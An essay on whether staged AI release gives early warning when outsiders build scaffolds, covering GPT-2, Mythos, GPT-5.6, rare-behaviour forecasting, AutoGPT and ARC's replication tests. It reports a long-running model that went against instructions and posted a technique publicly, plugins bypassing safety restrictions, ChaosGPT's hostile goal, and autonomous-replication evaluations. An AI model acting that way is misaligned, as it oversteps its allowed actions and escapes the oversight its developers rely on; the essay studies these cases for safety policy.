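# Community-built scaffolds and the early warning that staged AI release is meant to give

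## Scaffolds, public interfaces and release in stages

Staged access means releasing a new AI model to a small group of users before larger groups, or with few features before adding more. The developer decides before each step whether to take it. AI companies use staged access mainly for models that could do harm in the wrong hands, currently above all those that are good at breaking into computer systems. While the group is small, a dangerous ability can be discovered before many people have access to it. Evidence of such an ability is an early warning if it reaches the developer while limits on access can still prevent wider harm.

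Software from outside the company complicates this. Once programmers can reach a model from their own programs, they write software that gives it tools, feeds its output back to it and lets it try again. Such software is usually called a scaffold. With a scaffold, an unchanged model may complete tasks that it failed in the developer's tests. Community scaffolds are built outside the company that made the model, by hobbyists, academics or small firms.

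### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It cannot open a file or run a program itself. It can only produce text describing the action, which another program must carry out.

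That other program is the scaffold. It supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and controls the order in which things happen. Many sources call it a harness. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that calls the model and handles its requests, but acknowledges that many products ignore the difference. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as the same thing. "Scaffold" has that broad sense below. A model together with its scaffold is an agent.

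One of the guide's sample tasks is to fix a login page that lets visitors in when the password field is empty. Suppose a programmer gives this bug to a simple scaffold with tools for reading files, editing files and running the project's tests. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the format for calling it, and the bug report. It sends this to the model as one block of text. The model also replies in text, perhaps with a sentence about where the password check probably is, followed by a request, in the agreed format, to read a particular file. At this point the model has finished its reply and nothing on the computer has changed.

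The scaffold's code now picks out the request, confirms that the file is inside the project, reads it from the disk and appends its contents to the text so far. It sends all of this back to the model as a second prompt, which is the first to contain the faulty code. The model's next reply may request an edit that makes the code reject empty passwords, and the one after it a test run. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the following prompt so that the model can correct its own edit, which would be impossible in a single question and answer. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

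### The parts of a scaffold

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. It divides H into six parts: an interface that turns raw signals into something the model can use, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and progress, and a layer that checks and constrains what happens. People who cannot retrain a model can try to get more out of it by adjusting any of these parts.

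Instructions are the easiest part of a scaffold to add. A single line telling the model to reproduce the bug before editing the code may change the result. But Guo and colleagues point out that better wording cannot supply knowledge the model lacks or keep track of a situation that changes during the work. Tools can do some of that. They determine which actions the model can take, and the format of their results matters too. The survey credits SWE-agent, an earlier system for repairing software, with first showing that redesigning this interface could substantially raise scores on a test of real software bugs without changing the model.

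A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long repair job overflows it. The scaffold's memory and context management therefore has to drop old material, summarise it, or save it to disk and bring it back when relevant. The control loop determines when to call the model again, when to retry and when to give up. This is harder on long jobs because small errors compound. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time and nothing repairs a mistake, the whole job succeeds only about 36% of the time.

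A scaffold can also check a model's work and choose among several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts; pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. If each independent attempt at a task has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that fixes a given bug one time in five will therefore fix it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Someone or something still has to recognise the good attempt. A test suite can do that for a bug fix, but there is no similarly mechanical check for a business plan. Anthropic contrasts pass@k with the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. At 75% per attempt, three attempts all succeed about 42% of the time. A customer-service firm needs that consistency, but someone trying to break into a server may need only one success,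 so pass@k is often the relevant measure for security.

Finally, a scaffold can call other models, so that one plans the repair, another writes it and a third reviews it. Developers now sell this arrangement themselves. OpenAI's model announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), introduced an "ultra" mode that passes parts of a job to subagents, which are agents working under the first.

### Effective capability and elicitation

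Effective capability is what a model can do together with the scaffold it runs in. Any test of an agent measures this combination, as Anthropic's guide states. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task without retraining it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance that better elicitation later gets from the same model. For example, if a model completes 30 of 100 security tasks in a developer's test, and 45 of them half a year later with an outsider's scaffold, the gap was 15 percentage points.

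The developer cannot get that number from its own test results, because the number depends on scaffolds that nobody has written yet. It can only test as hard as it can with the scaffolds it has and leave a margin for later ones.

The word "elicitation" fits some gains better than others. A clearer prompt brings out an ability the model already had from training, while a scaffold that connects the model to a search engine or a specialist program adds something from outside. The distinction doesn't matter to the victim of an attack, but it matters in practice to the developer. A tester can look for latent ability by varying prompts and allowing more attempts, but cannot try every tool that someone might one day attach.

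### Weights, APIs and what "public" means

How much outsiders can build and how much control the developer keeps depend on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the copies back, so staging the release by user group does little to limit access after that.

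A hosted model stays on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. People use it through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send text to the model and receive its output. The company can filter this traffic, close an account or switch the model off. But the scaffold usually runs on the customer's side. In the login example, the company would receive a series of increasingly long texts about a password check, but not the program that assembled them. Such a program would work poorly through a chat window because a person would have to copy every tool result across by hand, whereas an API lets the loop run thousands of times unattended.

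A public API lets anyone who opens an account, accepts the terms and pays call the model from their own software, without first getting approval for a particular project. A model can be on an API without being public in this sense. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, an entry in the company's documentation for programmers, gives the name software uses to call its most advanced security models, then says that access needs separate approval. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the same type of arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws. Only participants can reach it, through Anthropic's own API and three cloud platforms. Approved users can write scaffolds too, but there are far fewer of them, and the company knows who they are.

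### Three ways to stage access

The most familiar way to stage a release is to let a few organisations use the model first, then more, then everyone. Each period with a fixed group of users and a fixed set of features is one stage.

Developers also stage releases by feature, holding back a tool such as web browsing or lifting safeguards only for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT‑5.6 Sol without the filters that screen other customers' security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version further trained for security work.

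That further training makes Red an example of staging by size or variant, as was OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT‑2 in successively larger sizes. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, Sol responded to 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak's Blue tier, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the Red tier's model, responded to 95.0%. These figures measure refusals, not skill. For the most sensitive requests, removing the filters hardly changed how often the model responded, while switching to the other variant greatly increased it.

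Anthropic stages release by both variant and feature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. The two perform almost equally where the safeguards rarely intervene. On a test of scientific work by agents, for example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The restricted and public stages therefore run at the same time, and outsiders can already build scaffolds around nearly everything the model does outside the blocked areas.

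### Restricted releases in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers get comparable tools. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners. By 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) was published, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

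Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, which limits how much time one company can gain by being cautious. Anthropic later offered the underlying ability more widely in the Fable models, though a government directive forced it to take Fable 5 offline for a time in June. Mythos 5.2, the current version, remains restricted.

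OpenAI followed on 26 June with a limited preview of the GPT‑5.6 series. Here the US government had asked for the restriction, and OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported roughly 20 approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release on 9 July, only thirteen days after the preview began.

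OpenAI also gave a technical reason for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. The company said that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing in phases. This comes close to a developer admitting that the elicitation gap exists. The preview was also meant to show whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

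The release of the next large model, GPT‑6 Astra, was faster still. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme in September, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow within days. Yet it was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and the company had already delayed it for extra safety tests. OpenAI kept its strongest security capabilities for a small group of testers.

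On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialised successor in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), published in the magazine Fortune, reported that a select group of Daybreak Red customers would get the model first and that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. Researchers had used it to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. The total was more than five times that of a July study that used GPT‑5.6 Sol. Shao adds that Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

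These stages lasted from a few days to many months, and in each of them the first users could show the developer only what the model did in the scaffolds they had at the time. The Sol preview ran partly through the API, so its customers could write their own software around the model, but they were about 20 organisations with thirteen days. Everyone else could start on 9 July, and they did not necessarily have to build scaffolds from scratch. Some scaffolds accept any model, as Hugging Face notes, so a builder can refine one on an older model and plug in the new one when its API opens. After that, scaffolds keep changing, but the developer has no further planned step at which to pause. Does staged release still warn the developer when outsiders keep improving the scaffold?

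## How a limited stage is supposed to give warning

Under staged access, a developer treats the absence of alarming events among the first users as a reason to let in more. For example, McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that wider access to GPT‑5.6 depended on the limited release going well.

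European guidance contains the same idea. In its summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives the example of a developer that first offers API access to registered users, then widens access after successful monitoring. Under such a plan, the first community scaffolds would appear while the developer could still delay or decide against wider access.

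A lack of reported problems during a limited stage is good evidence that a model has no dangerous ability only if such an ability would probably have come to light during that stage. OpenAI's release of GPT‑2 in 2019 is the standard example, and the company documented it in unusual detail.

### GPT‑2, one size at a time

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but declined to release it. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters instead, and in May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying each before the next. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May,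 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.) Anyone could download a released version, so at each step OpenAI controlled only the versions it had not yet released.

OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Before the May release, the company considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size and how soon others might publish an equivalent. It also looked for evidence of real use and asked experts about uses it could not observe.

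Four research groups then examined both the 774‑million version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre looked at extremist uses. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection and the University of Oregon on bias. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774‑million version could change that plan.

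In one group of Cornell's subjects, 72% judged GPT‑2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the samples. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could retrain GPT‑2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, however, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774‑million‑parameter version and 6.07 for the 355‑million one. The small increase over the 774‑million version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

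So the absence of observed misuse doesn't fully explain GPT‑2's release. Middlebury's result was just the sort of finding that a limited stage is meant to produce, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. The comparison between sizes was better evidence than the absence of misuse, because it showed directly how little the next step would add. But it covered only what the partners had thought to measure. By August outsiders had also built software on the smaller versions, including DeepTabNine, which completes computer code. Code was not on the list of likely uses that OpenAI had published in February.

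Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan, partly so that later developers would have a complete example to study. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, praised the intention but doubted that the fanfare was justified.

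### The case for learning from use

OpenAI kept its next large model, GPT‑3, on its own computers and opened it in 2020 as a private test through an API, where the company could see much more of what people did than before. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software, but went on to stop hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs, expecting propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond, which is a better reason to expand access than not having seen any misuse.

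OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest general argument for doing so. If AI improves through a series of steadily more useful systems, experience with each system is the best preparation for the next. Society also gets time to adapt, and real use exposes threats that theory would miss. But if progress comes in a sudden leap, earlier experience may be of little use, and a new scaffold can cause such a leap between two releases.

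OpenAI linked its early caution over GPT‑2 to the older view that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting GPT‑2's history. The 2019 record supports Brundage at least in that OpenAI released the model in stages, and did research and published between releases.

A more recent success involved no outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work unaided for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards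 caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

That was an early warning, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI was monitoring a small number of users, and the failures appeared while the model worked, without anyone having to invent a new way of using it.

A limited stage adds little if a developer's tests draw out nearly everything a model can do, the developer leaves a safety margin for what they miss, and its monitoring reliably stops misuse. The stage matters most when those defences are weak and the new model can do appreciably more than models already on the market. A developer in that position might at first withhold powerful scaffolding as well as limit the number of users.

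### What has to hold

A limited stage that produces no warning justifies the next stage only under four conditions. Its users must try as hard, and in as many different ways, as later users will. The stage must last longer than discovery takes. The developer must be able to notice when someone makes a discovery, and it must still be able to withdraw access when it learns of one.

### Effort and variety

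A hypothetical example illustrates how much depends on who the early users are. Suppose a certain scaffold would make a new model dangerous, and each user independently finds it with probability p. The probability that at least one of the n users in a stage finds it is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a bug, where n is the number of attempts.

Let p, the chance that a given user finds the scaffold, be 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 50 partners finds it is then about 0.5%. Adding another 150 partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, raises the chance only to 2%. Among a million users, at least one will almost certainly find it, and on average about 100 will. If none of the first 50 partners finds it, a developer who initially put the chance that such a scaffold exists at 50% should lower that estimate only to 49.9%.

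Partners' skill can make up for their small number. If the 50 partners are experts who each have a 1 in 20 chance of success, at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. If none does, the same starting probability of 50% falls to about 7%.

Danger may also be a matter of degree, with many scaffolds of varying quality instead of one that people either find or miss. Suppose each user builds one scaffold and the scores are normally distributed. The best of 50 independent draws is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. On a test where the typical scaffold scores 40% and the standard deviation is 5 points, the best score would be roughly 51% in a limited stage with 50 users and 64% in a public stage with a million. That gap is modest for 20,000 times as many users, and it would close if the limited-stage users were experts whose typical scaffold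 scored 53%. But this result depends heavily on the normal distribution. If a few scaffolds are far better than the rest, perhaps because someone attached a tool nobody else thought of, the public stage gains much more.

Both calculations treat users as independent, but builders copy one another. If the 50 experts all start from the same few public scaffolds, they may amount to only five separate attempts, and the chance of a discovery drops from 92% to 23%. A million users copy too, but if one in a hundred tries something original, the chance at p = 1/10,000 is still 63%. Copying also spreads a discovery and lets one builder finish what another began, and the formula leaves out both effects.

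Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. Suppose that half the time all 50 experts overlook the same thing and none can find the scaffold, and that the rest of the time each has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. The average chance per expert is still 1 in 20, but the group now finds the scaffold only about half the time, and inviting more experts with the same blind spot does not help.

Project Glasswing had strengths and weaknesses of this kind. Its first partners also included Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026), and most of the others build or maintain critical software. It would be hard to assemble a better group for finding software flaws. But the partners had the model for defensive work, and probably few of them worked on scaffolds for fraud or extortion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long academic report on large AI models,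 acknowledges that staged release may not uncover every use. It suggests letting a neutral third party choose the early users to widen the range.

Computing power can partly substitute for users. Before the GPT‑5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run automated attacks on its own safeguards. However, it was looking for ways past the model's refusals, which is different from looking for scaffolds that make the model more capable.

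### Time

Stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper comparing release methods, estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. GPT‑2's stages took nine months in total, while the GPT‑5.6 preview lasted thirteen days.

Suppose the 50 experts in the illustration need ten weeks to reach their 1 in 20 chance each, and that discoveries come at a steady rate. After two weeks, the chance that any of them has succeeded is about 40%, compared with 92% after the full ten weeks. It may be even lower, since people spend their first days learning how a new model behaves, though scaffolds carried over from older models might turn something up on the first afternoon. Short stages are therefore better at revealing what existing scaffolds can do than what people will invent later.

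### Seeing a discovery and acting on it

A discovery gives no warning until the developer hears of it. If each expert who finds the dangerous scaffold has an even chance of reporting it, the 92% falls to 72%. A company may keep quiet because it regards its scaffold as a trade secret, and the foundation models report raises the concern that outside auditors could lose their early access if they share unflattering results. With GPT‑2, OpenAI could see only what people published or discussed, and it admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. A developer can see more through an API. During the GPT‑5.6 preview, OpenAI could respond to suspicious activity by reviewing related conversations across an account, which helps to distinguish a persistent attacker from a security worker asking similar questions.

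The warning must also arrive while the developer can still restrict access. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, and the company could no longer restrict access, whatever it learned afterwards. Mythos 5 was hosted, so Anthropic was able to cut off access for a time and later restore it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

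People keep what they have learned from a model after it is withdrawn. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model went against its instructions and used a public code site to post a new technique for training small language models. The company quickly closed the submission, but several participants in a public contest had already seen the technique, and they used it in a string of record-setting entries.

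### Counting near misses

A developer can learn more from a quiet stage by measuring how close the model came to doing something alarming. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. A request that the model has refused a hundred times may still succeed on the next try, and the paper calls a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If this probability is p₁ for the first request, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance of at least one bad output from n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each request.

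Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to contain the worst ones that a large public will send. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. At these high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. Extending the line gives an estimate for, say, the worst request in 100,000.

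The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated how well the most effective request would work 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The researchers also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a running measure of how close a model is to failure.

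This is much more informative than a count of incidents for a developer deciding whether to go from 50 users to a million. But Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that only their number grows. They suggest using data from a limited release to make the test realistic, but note that such data doesn't account for changes over time. They also acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that people put models to new uses.

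A new scaffold is that kind of change, because it alters what requests contain as well as how many there are. In 2023, AutoGPT ran GPT‑4 in a loop and sent it requests that would rarely have appeared in a sample of ordinary chats.

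## The agent loop: AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

OpenAI launched GPT‑4 on 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT customers could use it at once, but developers had to join a waiting list for the API. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch announcement, said the company would invite some developers that day and add others gradually to balance capacity with demand. The list therefore served mainly to ration computing capacity. OpenAI had done much of its safety work before the launch, spending six months adjusting the model's behaviour and engaging more than 50 experts to test it adversarially.

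OpenAI was more cautious with tools. On 23 March it gave a small set of users test access to plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services such as Expedia and Slack. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, which was one reason for widening access slowly. OpenAI's own browser plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran programs on a sealed-off machine with no internet connection. API users would have to wait until after the first test to build plugins into their own products.

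OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that many developers were already trying similar ideas. One was Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company. The code repository for his program, AutoGPT, dates from 16 March, two days after GPT‑4's launch and a week before the plugins, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives 30 March as the program's release date.

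BabyAGI followed within days. Its maker, Yohei Nakajima, told Fortune (2023) that the original idea was a company run entirely by GPT‑4. Nakajima was primarily an investor and new to the code-sharing site GitHub, and he was surprised when other developers began running the program. Sources give different dates for BabyAGI, partly because Nakajima described a longer version on Twitter on 28 March and published the short one later. Latent Space dates the published code to 2 April. Ecosyste.ms records it at 00:40 GMT on 3 April, which was still the evening of 2 April in the United States.

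In early April, a hobbyist with GPT‑4 API access could let the model search the web, write files and run code on an ordinary computer, while OpenAI was still testing much narrower tools with a few customers. People on the waiting list could also run AutoGPT, using a setting that relied only on the older GPT‑3.5. OpenAI opened the GPT‑4 API to all existing paying customers on 6 July, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). That was fourteen weeks after AutoGPT's release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* reports that millions of developers had asked for access by then.

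### How the two programs worked

BabyAGI was the simpler of the two, with about 105 lines of working code. The user typed in an objective, such as organising a small conference, and a first task, such as drawing up a plan. The program took that task from the top of its list and sent it to OpenAI's API with the objective and any relevant results from earlier tasks. The model replied with text, perhaps a plan that included finding a hall and inviting speakers, and the program saved this as the result.

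The program made a second API call with the objective, the latest result and the current task list to get new tasks, and a third to put the list in a better order. It then took the task at the top and started again, in a loop with no built-in end. Nakajima's code labels the three calls as the execution, task creation and prioritisation agents, but each was just a different prompt.

BabyAGI stored its past results in a vector database, which keeps each piece of text with a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the program could find old results that resembled the current task without putting the whole history into every prompt.

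This version had no way to act. When the task was to book a hall, it produced a paragraph about booking a hall. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, documentation for a reimplementation of the program, shows the same problem. Without tools, the program can list tasks but gets no concrete results from carrying them out.

AutoGPT was much larger than BabyAGI, at about 7,300 lines, and appealed to users mostly because of its tools. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program combined these with a list of available commands and some material from memory, and sent the result to GPT‑4. GPT‑4 had to reply in a fixed format, giving its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command to carry out next. It wrote a new plan in each reply, whereas BabyAGI had a separate prioritisation step.

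AutoGPT then displayed the command and waited for the user's approval. If the user approved, it ran a search, opened a page, wrote a file, executed code or started another agent. It then added the outcome to memory for the next prompt. GPT‑3.5 did the cheaper work of summarising files. Users could skip the approvals by switching on a continuous mode. The documentation, *Auto-GPT*, called this mode potentially dangerous and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. A slightly later version of *Auto-GPT* recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, for work that needed high security.

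### A run that goes wrong

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a post on the blog of the software company Jina AI, reproduces one step from a real run. The agent, VueGPT, had to create a to-do-list website with Vue, a toolkit for building web pages. GPT‑4 proposed checking for a newer version of Vue before starting. Its reasoning was that the latest version would have the newest features and fixes, its criticism of the plan was "None", and its command was a Google search for the latest version.

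This was a sensible first step, since most of GPT‑4's training data ended in September 2021, but the rest of such a run could still fail. Suppose the search leads to a long page of release notes. The standard GPT‑4 model could take in 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly twelve pages, and the goals, commands and memories already took up part of that. AutoGPT therefore has the page summarised, and the summary describes the new features but omits the version number. GPT‑4 then writes the site's files for the version it knows from training, which causes an error when the program runs them with the newer version.

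The model now edits the files several times, and each attempt adds text to the prompt until the first search no longer fits. The memory lookup retrieves passages that resemble the current problem, including the old plan to check Vue's version. It doesn't retrieve the answer, because the summary left it out. GPT‑4 proposes the same search again and gets the same page and another summary that omits the answer. In continuous mode, this can repeat until the user notices or the money runs out.

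According to Xiao, many users reported such loops, some after leaving the program running overnight. Xiao blamed the small set of commands and GPT‑4's weakness at dividing a large problem into suitable parts. OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Latent Space, gave another explanation, which is that a language model is unaware of its own limits, including its finite context window. A forgetful person may start taking notes, but GPT‑4 did so only if the scaffold prompted it to, and it then had to select what to record.

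### Errors and costs multiply

Even without a loop, small mistakes add up. If a job needs n steps in a row and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of finishing is about 36% for twenty steps and 8% for fifty. Xiao gave fifty steps as the average for a small AutoGPT task.

If the agent notices and fixes half its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 60% over twenty steps and 28% over fifty. AutoGPT tried to do this by having GPT‑4 criticise its own plans, but GPT‑4 missed the same kinds of mistakes when criticising as when planning. The formula also assumes that every error is fatal and independent of the others. Some errors are harmless, while others, like the wrong version of Vue, make all the later steps more likely to fail.

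Each step also cost money. GPT‑4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. Xiao assumed that a step used 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply, nearly filling the context window. At that rate, a step cost $0.288 and fifty steps cost $14.40. If only 8% of runs succeeded and failed runs also went the full fifty steps, each success would cost about $180. This is a high estimate, since many steps would use fewer tokens. Richards and the other developers reported that a full day's work on AutoGPT could easily cost as much as $20.

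Xiao also complained that AutoGPT couldn't save a successful run as a reusable procedure. Someone who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay again for a Thanksgiving one. Likewise, an attacker who succeeded once would not have found the next attempt cheaper or more reliable.

### What ARC had already tried

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, ran GPT‑4 in a loop before AutoGPT did. OpenAI had given ARC early access to the model, and ARC was testing for autonomous replication, meaning whether an agent could obtain money and computing power, make copies of itself and keep running without human help. ARC's simple loop let GPT‑4 execute code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself.

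ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. When OpenAI reported the result at GPT‑4's launch, it cautioned that the experiments were preliminary, that ARC had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for the task, and that ARC had not yet tested the final version that customers would use. ARC published more information on 17 March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), the day after AutoGPT's repository was created.

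A fuller account came later in the year, after the public had already been using such loops for months. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents from language models and tools and gave them twelve tasks, all listed in *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of testing methods. The easier tasks included searching a computer for a password and finding facts on Wikipedia. Others included creating a Bitcoin wallet, identifying a company's new employees, carrying out a targeted phishing attack and building another language-model agent. An agent capable of autonomous replication should be able to do almost all of them. The four agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

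Kinniment and colleagues concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune these models were very unlikely to come close to autonomous replication. But they did not think their tests could rule out that agents in the near future would succeed. The quality of the scaffold and prompts seemed to affect results significantly, and they knew of many ways to improve their agents. More training by the developer could also help substantially, even if it was unrelated to replication.

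AutoGPT gave the conclusion about casual users a much wider but uncontrolled test. In seven days it received 44,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Within two weeks people had built extensions, copies and tools for managing several agents. Someone gave the program the goal of destroying humanity, and this agent, ChaosGPT, reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about people. As far as anyone could tell, none of these projects made GPT‑4 capable of the replication ARC had worried about.

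That supports ARC's finding, but 44,000 stars do not represent 44,000 independent attempts, because most people were running the same program with much the same prompts and faults. They also publicised striking demonstrations rather than measured success rates. Controlled tests from the same year were more useful for judging ability. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic working websites, the best GPT‑4 agent in the original experiments succeeded 10.59% of the time, according to the same survey.

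AutoGPT was better evidence about what people would do. ARC could show that an agent failed when its researchers ran it, but not how soon outsiders would build their own, how many people would want one, or whether they would let it act without approval. Within about a month of GPT‑4's launch, outsiders had built AutoGPT, and large numbers of people wanted an autonomous agent even though it worked badly. The most popular program came with a switch for removing human approval.

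### A cheap warning or a broken schedule

The episode can be seen as support for gradual release. Agent loops became popular while programs built on the best available model still frequently got stuck, so developers, researchers and governments learned, with little harm done, that outsiders would try to make models autonomous almost immediately. On this view, OpenAI gained by letting outsiders experiment early. Otherwise, an easily discovered technique might have gone unused until models were far more reliable, and the first popular agent might have been able to do real damage.

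The warning came without much harm only because GPT‑4 happened to be weak at long tasks. OpenAI could not choose when somebody would write AutoGPT, and the same few thousand lines of code would have worked with a stronger model. The episode also revealed little about how close GPT‑4 was to being dangerous, because a loop that fails for many reasons can improve suddenly when one of them is removed.

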